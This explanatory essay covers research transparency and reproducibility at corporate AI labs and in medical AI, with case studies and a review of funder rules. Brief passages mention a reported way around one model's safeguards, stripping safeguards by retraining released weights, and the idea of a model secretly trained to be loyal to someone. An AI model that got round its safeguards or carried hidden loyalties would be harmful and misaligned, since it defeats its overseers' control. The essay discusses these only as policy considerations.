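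Releasing the code in 2020 would not by itself have revealed this problem, because running it on the old images would have reproduced the old scores. The problem is one of replicability, which has to be tested on new patients with a model that somebody can run. There was also a hint of it in the old mammograms, where the model recalled 10.9% of women scanned with a newer type of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned with an older type from the same manufacturer.

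*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when doctors work with the model. The study used records from 45,602 women and replaced the second human reader with the model. At one centre, if the two readings disagreed, a pair of experts made the final decision, a step called arbitration. At the other, every proposed recall went to arbitration. Twenty-two readers took part in these arbitrations. The final results were about as good with the model as with two human readers. Screening caught 49.2% of cancers with the model and 48.0% without it, and using the model would have reduced the readers' time by an estimated 36 to 44%.

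The experts overruled the model in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Most of these cancers had originally been found only later, between screenings or at the next one. Kelly and colleagues had estimated that using the model as a second reader would raise the number of cancers found by about 18 to 20%, but they could not include the experts' final decisions. When Warren and colleagues included them, the number of cancers found hardly changed (7.8 per 1,000 women compared with 7.6). The model may still save radiologists a lot of work, but its advantage over individual readers mostly disappeared in the full screening process.

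All three studies of the system have Google employees among their authors, so none is the independent test that Haibe-Kains and colleagues had wanted to make possible. NHS hospitals and British universities did take a large part in the two 2026 studies, and the teams excluded women whose images Google had already used to train the model. Warren and colleagues also published the dataset behind their main findings as a supplementary table, which partly meets the critics' request for data that others can reanalyse. The images are still available on application, and approval takes two to 12 weeks.

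Xi and Golden (2026), who work at Google, write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that proving the system effective in actual clinical practice will take more work. The findings will inform EDITH, a British trial that compares several AI tools at 30 sites, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

### AlphaFold 3 and its missing code

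In 2021, DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and released its code and weights. Biologists used it widely and built new methods on it. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs.

When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024, readers got pseudocode and a web server instead of the code. The server allowed ten predictions a day for non-commercial use and accepted only certain ligands, the small molecules that attach to a protein, as most drugs do.

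Ten scientists objected in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, disclosed in the letter that he had reviewed the paper and had repeatedly asked for the code but never got it. The letter also said that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort", and that *Nature* was applying its policies unequally. More than 1,000 people eventually signed, including at least four who also co-wrote the mammography critique, Benjamin Haibe-Kains, Casey Greene, Michael Hoffman and Anshul Kundaje.

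DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20 predictions a day, and a reader of Retraction Watch pointed out that a dozen students could together run some 7,000 predictions a month. That is a fair answer to the complaint about the daily limit. One standard test in the AlphaFold 3 paper had 428 proteins with ligands attached, which would have taken one person 43 days at ten predictions a day but a dozen people only a few days. But having more users did not get around the restriction on ligands. Outsiders could not enter a new drug candidate at all, so they could not test one of the paper's main claims.

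The failure to give Dunbrack the code is harder to defend than the decision not to publish it. Reviewers work in confidence, so letting one run the program would have revealed much less to competitors than a public release. Skipper said the reviewers had received the pseudocode, but pseudocode only lets a reviewer judge whether the method makes sense. Reviewers need the program itself to test how well it predicts a protein structure they already know.

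### *Nature*'s defence

Skipper mentioned biosecurity as one of the things editors consider. A program that predicts how molecules bind to proteins could conceivably help someone design a toxin, and DeepMind had consulted outside experts about such risks. But DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had also told *Nature*'s news reporters that the company needed to protect Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs commercially. Within about a week of publication, DeepMind promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The biosecurity risk is unlikely to have changed in a week, so the commercial reason probably mattered more. Still, giving the weights only to approved academics could also be a way to limit misuse, so outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

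Later in May, a *Nature* editorial gave a different defence. Companies pay for most of the world's research, and much of it never appears in a journal. The editors wanted companies to submit their work to peer review, even if the journal sometimes had to accept less than full openness. Without the paper, outsiders would presumably have had less information about AlphaFold 3, and no referee would have examined the claims.

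In reply to this kind of argument, Wankowicz and colleagues accepted in their letter that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought that a company that discloses this little should announce its results on its own website and not get the prestige of a scientific publication. Editors can insist on code and lose some papers, or relax the rule and leave readers unsure what the journal's approval means. If they relax it only for famous laboratories, they also treat other authors unfairly. A university team that refused to show its code to a referee would probably have had a harder time.

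### What DeepMind released in November 2024

DeepMind kept its promise on 11 November 2024, two days before the six months were up. Anyone can download the inference code. Academics can apply for the weights, and DeepMind decides who gets them. The terms forbid commercial use and using the predictions to train a competing model. DeepMind did not release the training code.

This was a big improvement on the server. University laboratories with the weights can run as many predictions as their computers allow, with any ligand, on a copy that DeepMind can't quietly change. They can now test the claim about drug-like molecules. But they can't retrain the model to see how much the result depends on the choice of training data or on chance. Researchers in industry, who know a lot about which drug molecules bind to which proteins, can't use the weights for their work.

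### Did the pseudocode really cost months?

Several teams started to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the paper before DeepMind released anything, so there is a direct test of the letter's claim.

| Program | Developer | Released | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Almost 4 months |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 6 months |

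The claim was right. These times include training the models as well as writing the code, but a reader who wants predictions needs both the code and a trained model. The teams were also unusually capable and had a lot of computing power, so an ordinary biology laboratory would have taken much longer or, more likely, would not have tried.

The pseudocode also contained mistakes. Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that wrote its own version, reported several apparent errors, including one in a formula that scales the training error. ByteDance, which built a version called Protenix, said it had corrected typographical errors and settled ambiguous steps. A specialist may notice that a formula looks wrong, but without the code, finding out what DeepMind actually did takes guesswork and experiments. Raff found the same thing on a smaller scale when he tried to reproduce papers with terse pseudocode.

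But the results also give *Nature* some support. Chai Discovery reported that its model, Chai-1, predicted the ligand's position correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. So a description without code was enough for a strong team to reach about the same accuracy, although Chai-1's designers added ideas of their own, so this does not prove that the description was complete. The similar result also makes DeepMind's claims about AlphaFold 3's performance more believable. By Raff's standard, in which somebody writes new code and gets similar results, the AlphaFold 3 paper did fairly well.

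The months of work also had some benefit. The MIT team released Boltz-1 with its training code and weights and allowed commercial use, which DeepMind never did for AlphaFold 3. If DeepMind had released everything in May, fewer people would have had a reason to build an open alternative. But several groups spent money and computing time solving the same problem in parallel, and for half a year most biologists could use AlphaFold 3 only through the server.

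### Why the second protest achieved more

Haibe-Kains and colleagues disputed the paper through the journal's formal process. They submitted their critique on 1 February 2020, and the journal accepted it in August and published it in October, together with Google's reply. Readers therefore waited more than eight months for the missing hyperparameters. Wankowicz and colleagues posted their letter online, and DeepMind made its promise within days, after about 500 people had signed.

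The two cases probably differed in more than publicity. Thousands of biologists had used AlphaFold 2 and wanted to work with its successor, while few people outside hospitals and imaging companies had any use for a mammography model. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 in full, so it could hardly claim that such a model couldn't be released. By the time it released AlphaFold 3's weights, academics could already get similar programs from competitors, so keeping the model closed would have gained it less. Google faced none of these pressures in 2020, and it could also cite concerns about patients and medical regulation as reasons to withhold its model.

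Given its timing, the letter likely had some effect. But DeepMind may have been planning an academic release before anyone complained, in which case the letter only brought the announcement forward. The letter did not visibly affect the paper's status, and *Nature* did not make that status depend on the release.

### Two later systems from companies

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, is a set of instructions that make an existing language model play a panel of doctors, who discuss a case and decide which question to ask or which test to order next. It has no weights of its own. Microsoft first described it in a preprint in June 2025. At the time, it did not release the code or the benchmark it had built from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but said it was exploring a public release of the benchmark.

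A software company soon wrote its own version from the preprint and put it on GitHub. This was much easier than rebuilding AlphaFold 3, since nobody had to train a model. Reproducing the scores is harder. In the preprint, one language model played the doctors, a second revealed the patient's test results when asked, and a third judged whether the diagnosis was correct. The best results came from a commercial OpenAI model. To check the scores, an outsider needs Microsoft's exact instructions, the cases, and the same versions of all the models. Even if Microsoft released everything it controls, nobody could do this check once a supplier withdrew one of the models.

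Isomorphic Labs announced its drug-design system, IsoDDE, in February 2026 in a technical report on its website rather than in a journal. The company said the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how ligands bind to proteins. The report gave results but barely explained how the system works, and Isomorphic released no code, weights, pseudocode or public server.

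Isomorphic broke no journal's rules, and it did what Wankowicz and colleagues had said a company with little to disclose should do. But outsiders know far less about IsoDDE than they knew about AlphaFold 3 on the day *Nature* published it. They could rebuild AlphaFold 3 within months because they had its pseudocode, and Isomorphic gave them nothing comparable for IsoDDE.

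## Why do corporate AI labs withhold detail, and which of their reasons hold up?

Corporate AI labs have good reasons to withhold some things, such as a hospital's images or a method for breaking widely used encryption. But their main reason is competition, which began to matter much more once language models made money. Competition explains why a company withholds its weights and training methods, but not why it would leave out how it tested a model, which the other reasons rarely explain either.

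### How the labs became more secretive

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all of today's language models, and released code for it. OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, had a similar attitude to sharing. According to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. It later released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1.

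OpenAI first withheld a language model in February 2019, when it released only a small version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and released their own version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was probably too weak to do much harm, though the delay may have given people time to prepare.

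OpenAI's papers and reports show how its disclosure changed afterwards:

| Model | Design and size | Training data | Computing power | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Given | Described but not released | Not given | Released in stages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Given | Sources and proportions given | Given | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Only that it is a transformer | Only that it is public and licensed data | Not given | Withheld |
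| gpt-oss (2025) | Given | Described in general terms | Given | Released |

OpenAI became much more secretive about its training procedures with GPT-4, although Björkegren writes that OpenAI and much of the industry kept both weights and training procedures secret from GPT-3 onwards. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. OpenAI evidently saw that it could describe the tests without describing the training, since the report included results on many exams and benchmarks and a check for test questions that had slipped into the training data.

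In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made its review of papers stricter and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story, in which a current researcher says, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, thought the company now cared more about products than about publishing research for the public good. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

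Meta was more open at first. In February 2023 it announced a language model called Llama, shared the code and training details, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights a week later. Meta tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford this because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. In July 2025 he cited safety and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's transparency score also fell sharply that year.

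The reports now released with new models, often called system cards, can be very long, but they mostly cover what the finished model can do and how it behaves in safety tests. Training was still largely secret in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a risk report it published that May. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, writes that METR, where she works, had to tie every question to a specific risk and could not simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. All four answered a narrower question, saying they didn't use designs that let a model reason in something other than human language.

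### Why publishing pays less in AI than in medicine

A drug company can afford to publish its findings because it has patents. Once it has patented a molecule, rivals can read everything about it and still can't sell it until the patent runs out, normally 20 years after filing. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, makes this comparison in the article by 许 and says that AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because a rival can use the method in its own data centre without outsiders noticing. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta points out in the same article that nobody pays Google for it. (Google may not have tried very hard to collect. Technology companies often hold patents mainly so that they can sue back if somebody sues them.)

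A company without an enforceable patent has only its head start. Suppose a new training method is worth $v$ a month to a lab for as long as no rival has it. Rivals would discover it on their own after $T$ months, or could copy it $c$ months after reading a paper. If the lab waits $e$ months before it publishes, the paper costs it

$$v \times \max(0,\; T - e - c)$$

With made-up values of $10 million a month for $v$, 12 months for $T$ and three months for $c$, publishing at once costs $90 million. Waiting six months reduces the cost to $30 million, and waiting nine months to zero.

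This model fits the history fairly well. Language models earned little before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so $v$ was small and labs lost little by publishing. Björkegren notes that some observers also connected secrecy to commercial value, since the labs became secretive at about the time their models became economically useful. The model also shows why DeepMind might choose an embargo instead of a ban. $T$ is probably short because researchers often move between companies and take what they know with them, and after $T$ has passed a lab gains nothing from keeping the method secret.

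### Why companies published at all

Labs have published partly because researchers want them to. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* combines 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry. Companies published more when they tried harder to recruit, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. When researchers are scarce, they can insist on the right to publish.

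Researchers have good reason to insist on publishing. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. An accepted paper raised a researcher's chance of moving to a top technology company within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Allowing papers makes a lab more attractive to join, but each paper also helps rivals identify researchers to poach.

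A company may also learn from what outsiders do with its papers. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examines the papers and patents of listed American companies from 1990 to 2012. The companies' patents rarely cited their own papers, but the papers influenced outside research that the companies later used. In an extreme case, thousands of outsiders improved Google's transformer design, and both Google and its competitors used the improved design, Google in its Gemini models.

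Publishing also improves a company's reputation and can help it set a standard. Google released its machine learning framework TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. A company whose software is widely used can hire people who already know it, and outsiders find bugs for free. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), where GPT stands for "general-purpose technology", argues that giving away an AI model can benefit a company if the model has a wide enough range of uses and the company can protect its advantage by specialising in some of them. Meta fits this description because it can use language models in its social networks even if other companies have them too.

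If freedom to publish attracts researchers, a lab that restricts it should find hiring harder. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from August 2026 that seem consistent with this. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. It made almost half of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data compiled the figures from public information, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules.

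This is only a correlation, and several other things changed at the same time. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that were about to go public. Some also disliked the shift from open-ended research to products, a change that is hard to separate from the publication rules. The leavers' choice of new employers also doesn't suggest that they put publishing first. Over the past year 25% of them went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which disclose about as little about their main models as Google does.

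### Competition

Competition is one reason labs give for withholding detail. OpenAI cited it for GPT-4, DeepMind researchers described it to the *Financial Times*, and a DeepMind executive gave it as a reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. It applies to anything that would help a rival build or sell the same product, including the weights, training code, hyperparameters and recipe for the training data.

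There is good evidence that the worry is justified for weights. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models cost customers 70 to 90% less than equally capable closed models. A company that released the weights of its best model would have to compete with every firm that could run them.

Some companies that sell closed models also release open-weight ones, such as Google's Gemma family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models they give away are less capable than the ones they sell, which weakens these cases as counterexamples. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days later. Still, these releases show that competition is a reason for delay rather than for permanent secrecy. In 2025 OpenAI had still not released the weights of GPT-3, although anyone could download far better models from other companies.

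DeepSeek is a harder test of the labs' reasons for withholding detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers and that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. It also described the training method in a paper, and *Nature* published a revised version in September after review by eight referees. At the referees' request, DeepSeek added details about its data and the model's safety. It also disclosed that the reasoning training had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model, and explained how it had removed test questions from the training data. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately explained how they had done this for their flagship models.

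DeepSeek showed that a company near the front of the field could publish its main method, pass peer review and stay in business. But it was a challenger with a reputation to build and a hedge fund behind it, and a market leader would have had more to lose. DeepSeek also kept its training data and full training code private, and within about a week of the release, Hugging Face had started a project to rebuild them.

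Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding test results. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that, according to researchers who spoke to the *Financial Times*, DeepMind held back work in which Google's models did worse than others, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A rival can't build anything from the news that Gemini lost a comparison. But readers will get the wrong idea if a company publishes only its wins. Suppose two models are equally good, and the difference between their scores varies from test to test around zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one company publishes only the tests that its model wins, the average lead that readers see is

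$$3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

although there is no lead at all. Each published result could be perfectly reproducible.

Companies have a reason to keep some test questions private, because a question that appears online may end up in the next model's training data. They can still report how many questions there were, how they scored the answers, how many attempts the model got, and how much the score varied. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that concern about trade secrets led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over outside evaluators' publications. An evaluator could reveal a trade secret by describing how a model works, but a company can ask the evaluator to remove that passage without having a say over the results.

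### Internal tools

Google's health researchers said they withheld the training code for their mammography model because it depended on the company's internal systems. Any large lab could say the same today. A program that trains a model on thousands of chips has to schedule the work, move the data and recover when a machine fails, and much of the software that handles these tasks is specific to one company's data centres.

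DeepSeek wanted to release the software that runs its models for customers. It explained in April 2025 that the program now differed greatly from the public project it was based on, was closely tied to internal systems, and would need more maintenance than a small team could manage. DeepSeek decided instead to release the parts that would work elsewhere as separate libraries, and to share its improvements with existing public projects.

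Dependence on internal tools is a good reason for a lab not to promise that its code will work on other people's machines, but a poor reason to withhold code that others could still read. It doesn't justify withholding the hyperparameters, which fit in a short text file. Adapting code is also getting easier, since AI agents can now do much of the repair work, as they did for the conference papers in ReproBridge. Outsiders without access to a large cluster may still be able to run a smaller version of the experiment.

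### Data licences and copyright suits

Companies seldom say publicly that they withhold training data for fear of lawsuits, so one has to infer this motive from what they do. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, in February 2023, named its data sources, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, and their complaint relied on that passage. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2, with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta had probably written most of that paper before the suit, so the suit itself may not explain the missing detail, but Meta's lawyers could have anticipated the risk.

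Copyright cases can cost enough to make any company careful. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not.

Copyright and licences are a sound reason for not sharing the data. A company that has paid for a newspaper's archive can't put it online for everyone. But it can usually say that it has the archive, and OpenAI has announced many of its licensing deals. Fear of a lawsuit is an understandable reason to keep the list of sources secret, but it is hard to accept as a scientific one. Listing works it used lawfully does a company limited harm, and writers whose works were used unlawfully have a strong claim to know.

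The EU's AI Act now takes roughly this position. It requires companies that have put a new general-purpose model on the market since August 2025 to publish a summary of its training content, including the main data collections and the most heavily used websites, but it doesn't require them to release the data. The summary is too coarse for anyone to repeat the training, but it is more informative than "publicly available sources", and a company can publish it without releasing the data.

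None of this applies to training code, hyperparameters or test methods, since a learning rate infringes nobody's copyright.

### Patient privacy

Privacy was a good reason for Google to withhold its mammograms and, to a lesser extent, its model's weights. The same applies to companies that train chatbots on their users' conversations, which can contain medical details that people would tell no one else.

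But privacy is a reason to withhold data only when a company uses private records. Microsoft's benchmark for MAI-DxO consisted of cases that a journal had already published, so patient privacy can hardly be why the company held it back in 2025, though the journal's copyright might be. A company that does use private records can still describe them, for instance by giving the number of patients, the years, the type of scanner and the rules for excluding people. Health researchers have done this for decades in papers whose data they could not share.

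### Misuse

OpenAI cited the risk of misuse as its reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages and as one of two reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. The argument is strongest for withholding weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and if someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can't repair the copies others have downloaded. A company that keeps the weights private can change the model or switch it off.

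In June 2026, Anthropic turned off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. According to Sherwood News, the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models after learning of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem Anthropic played down. Anthropic could not have turned the models off for everyone if it had released their weights. The shutdown also hurt research, because anyone using the models in a study suddenly could no longer run it.

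The danger is also much greater than it was in 2019. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between the models' abilities and people's control over them was widening dangerously fast. Employees who fear that a model is too dangerous to release are probably not just protecting a product, although neither they nor their employers are neutral.

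The risk of misuse justifies less withholding than labs sometimes suggest, because some research is much riskier to publish than other research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) distinguishes between work on how models represent information internally, which is fairly unproblematic to publish, and some work on defending models against attack, which is safer to withhold because attackers could learn how to defeat the defences. A lab may also have to withhold the dangerous questions from a test of biological or cyber abilities, but it can still report who wrote them, how many there were and how the model's score compared with an expert's.

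Another objection, based on the GPT-2 replication, is that withholding a model only delays outsiders who can rebuild it within months. The delay still helps if people use it to prepare, and few groups can afford to rebuild the largest models today.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The best recent example of justified secrecy involves two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI. They announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The new "post-quantum" standards that the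 US government wants everyone to adopt use different mathematics and aren't affected.

When researchers find a bug in a program, its maker can often fix it within weeks, and the researchers can then publish the details. These weaknesses are in the mathematics of the encryption itself, so the only remedy is to replace it wherever people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several years for their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take longer. If the companies published the details now, attackers could start work at once, while most defenders could do little to protect themselves in time.

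The companies' case is also stronger because they don't keep all such work secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. At the end of November, days before the joint statement, the company published further AI-assisted results about the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum schemes. It seems to have withheld only what could endanger systems that people rely on.

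When labs withhold detail, outsiders can't check their claims. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because the discoverers can send their code to anyone who wants to test it. Only a small group of people can check the December findings that way. Readers have to trust two companies that benefit from a reputation for powerful models, although the government's reaction makes it unlikely that they invented the problem.

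Accounts differ on how much secrecy the government wanted. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relates a *New York Times* story that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's role to a secret regulatory regime. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that by 8 December the agency was denying that it was slowing AI. The joint statement announced no pause.

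Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who has won the Turing Award, had written about the dispute the day before the statement. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to respond. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing down research. Cryptographers trust their methods because many people have tried in public to break them and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a handful of labs. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

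Anthropic and OpenAI both cite her in support of continuing their research, but her argument also limits the case for secrecy. If others are likely to make the same discoveries, hiding the methods protects people only for a while. It also prevents cryptographers outside the two companies from helping to judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies have given no date for publishing the methods. They could reasonably wait until the most important systems have changed their encryption. Old data may still have only the weaker protection, which might justify waiting somewhat longer, but permanent secrecy would be much harder to defend.

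### When safety is a reason to share

Cotra presents safety as a reason to share research. She discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for a deal between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. The deal would rely mainly on "total research transparency", which roughly means that everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights, customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret.

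She argues for full transparency because so little is known about making AI safe. Outside evaluators now have to say in advance which facts they need, but they often can't know what matters until they have seen it. When METR prepared its risk report, company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had told it. When more people could discuss the material, they raised many new considerations. With full transparency, that discussion could start on the first day and include researchers at rival companies, who know the subject best and have a strong incentive to look for faults. They could also check whether a company was following an agreed rule or had secretly trained a model to be loyal to someone.

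A rule requiring every lab to share its methods would also weaken the competition argument. A lab that shares when others don't helps its rivals and gets nothing back, but under such a rule each lab would gain everyone else's secrets in exchange for its own. The leading labs would still lose out, and Cotra admits that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. She expects governments to manage, at most, a more limited system based on outside auditors.

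Shared research could also make AI more dangerous by helping every lab build stronger models sooner. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the article by 许 that AI research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, whether companies publish it or keep it secret. The proposal would let governments ban work they consider too risky once they have seen it. Without that power, labs that shared everything would mostly help each other go faster. Sharing only safety methods and test results would carry less of that risk, and the companies would lose much less by it.

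## How does the source of funding affect what must be shared?

Researchers who take public money usually have to make their papers free to read and, where they can, share their data, but few funders require them to release their code. A company that pays for its own research has no grant terms to follow, though it must still follow the rules of any journal it publishes in. It must also obey the law if it runs a drug trial, sells a medical device or offers a large AI model, but these laws don't require it to publish enough for others to repeat its work.

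### Duties from grants, journals and the law

A duty to share can come from a funder, a journal, or a law governing the activity or product. A funder writes its terms into the grant and can stop payments or refuse the next application. A journal can reject or retract a paper. A government can fine people whether or not they have taken public money or published a paper.

Of the rules on sharing, only grant terms depend on who pays for the research. Google paid for its breast-screening study, so no outside funder could demand the training code, but *Nature*'s code policy applied to the paper as it would to a university's. Companies can avoid journal rules, but not the law, by announcing results on their own websites, as Isomorphic Labs did with IsoDDE. A company that accepts a grant also accepts its terms, though these may be less strict for companies. For instance, small companies with certain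 federal research grants may withhold their data for 20 years.

The usual argument for grant terms is that taxpayers have already paid for the results. Nelson (2022), in *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, a White House memo, relied on it when she asked agencies to end the delay before the public can read papers. The argument applies to code as much as to papers, since the same grant paid for both. But American law has never followed it all the way. Since 1980, universities have been able to patent inventions they make with federal grants and sell licences to companies, on the theory that nobody would otherwise turn the inventions into products. The public may therefore pay for the research and again for the product. (A patent does at least have to describe the invention, which is more than one can say for secret training code.)

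The taxpayer argument also applies to some company research. Google's British mammograms came from the NHS, so taxpayers had paid to screen the women and to find out later which of them had cancer. That gives the public some claim on the results. No grant term could set out that claim, but the licence under which a company gets the images could, for instance by requiring the company to publish its hyperparameters and its model's predictions.

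### What the US National Institutes of Health requires

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has separate rules for data and papers. Since 25 January 2023, its data policy has applied to all research it wholly or partly funds that generates scientific data. Applicants submit a plan for managing and sharing the data, and the plan becomes a condition of the grant. NIH (2020) defines scientific data as recorded facts good enough to validate and replicate findings, whether or not anybody publishes them. Researchers must share the data by the time the paper appears or the grant ends, whichever comes first, so the policy also covers failed experiments that nobody writes up.

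NIH expects researchers to "maximize the appropriate sharing" of their data, within legal, ethical and technical limits. Many people who commented on the draft policy wanted sharing to be the default, with justified exceptions, but NIH decided against a uniform requirement. Under its guidance, researchers can share less because of a contract with a company or hospital, but not because a dataset is small or they think nobody will want it. The institute that awarded the grant checks compliance. If researchers don't comply, it can add conditions to the grant, end it or count the failure against future applications.

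In 2026 NIH made the plans much shorter. It had evaluated more than 1,100 and found that most were acceptable, at least after minor changes, but many were too long. It therefore introduced a form with seven elements, which applicants have had to use since 25 May (NIH, 2026). Five are now yes/no questions (Ohio State University Health Sciences Library, 2026). One is whether there will be "maximum appropriate sharing". Applicants who expect to share less have up to 300 words to explain why.

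*Evolving Data Management Plans* (2026), from DMP Tool, a service that helps researchers write such plans, warns that yes/no questions may remove much of the planning that has to happen before a team collects data. This could do harm in medicine, because a team that doesn't think about sharing until after it has recruited patients may find that the consent form doesn't allow it. But NIH can compare short, standard answers with what is in the repositories much more easily than it can check thousands of essays.

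NIH also no longer requires researchers to get permission before changing an approved plan, according to its *Implementation Update* (2026). Since October, they have only had to report the change in their annual progress report. A team can now withdraw a promise to share without asking first, and NIH will have to notice and object afterwards.

A team could follow NIH's data policy fully without sharing its training code. The old plans had a section on software and code, but applicants only had to say whether others would need special tools to use the data, according to New York Medical College's library guide. The new form has no question about code. NIH addresses code through advice on good practice, on which it asked researchers for comments (NIH, 2023).

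The rule for papers, which covers only their text, is stricter and simpler. Authors have to deposit the final manuscript of any paper accepted since 1 July 2025 in PubMed Central, NIH's free archive, and readers get it on the day of publication instead of waiting up to 12 months, as they did before. UCSC Office of Research's *NIH accelerates effective date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy* (2025) explains that NIH had planned to start at the end of 2025 but brought the date forward. The rule applies even if other funders contributed and the holder of the NIH grant isn't an author, according to Harvard Medical School's *What is the NIH Public Access Policy?*

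### White House policy since 2022

In an August 2022 memo, Nelson asked all federal agencies to make papers and the data behind them free by default at publication. Agencies were to have their policies in effect by the end of 2025, and each enforces its own. The memo set no such default for code, and it allowed exceptions for data that researchers can't lawfully or safely release.

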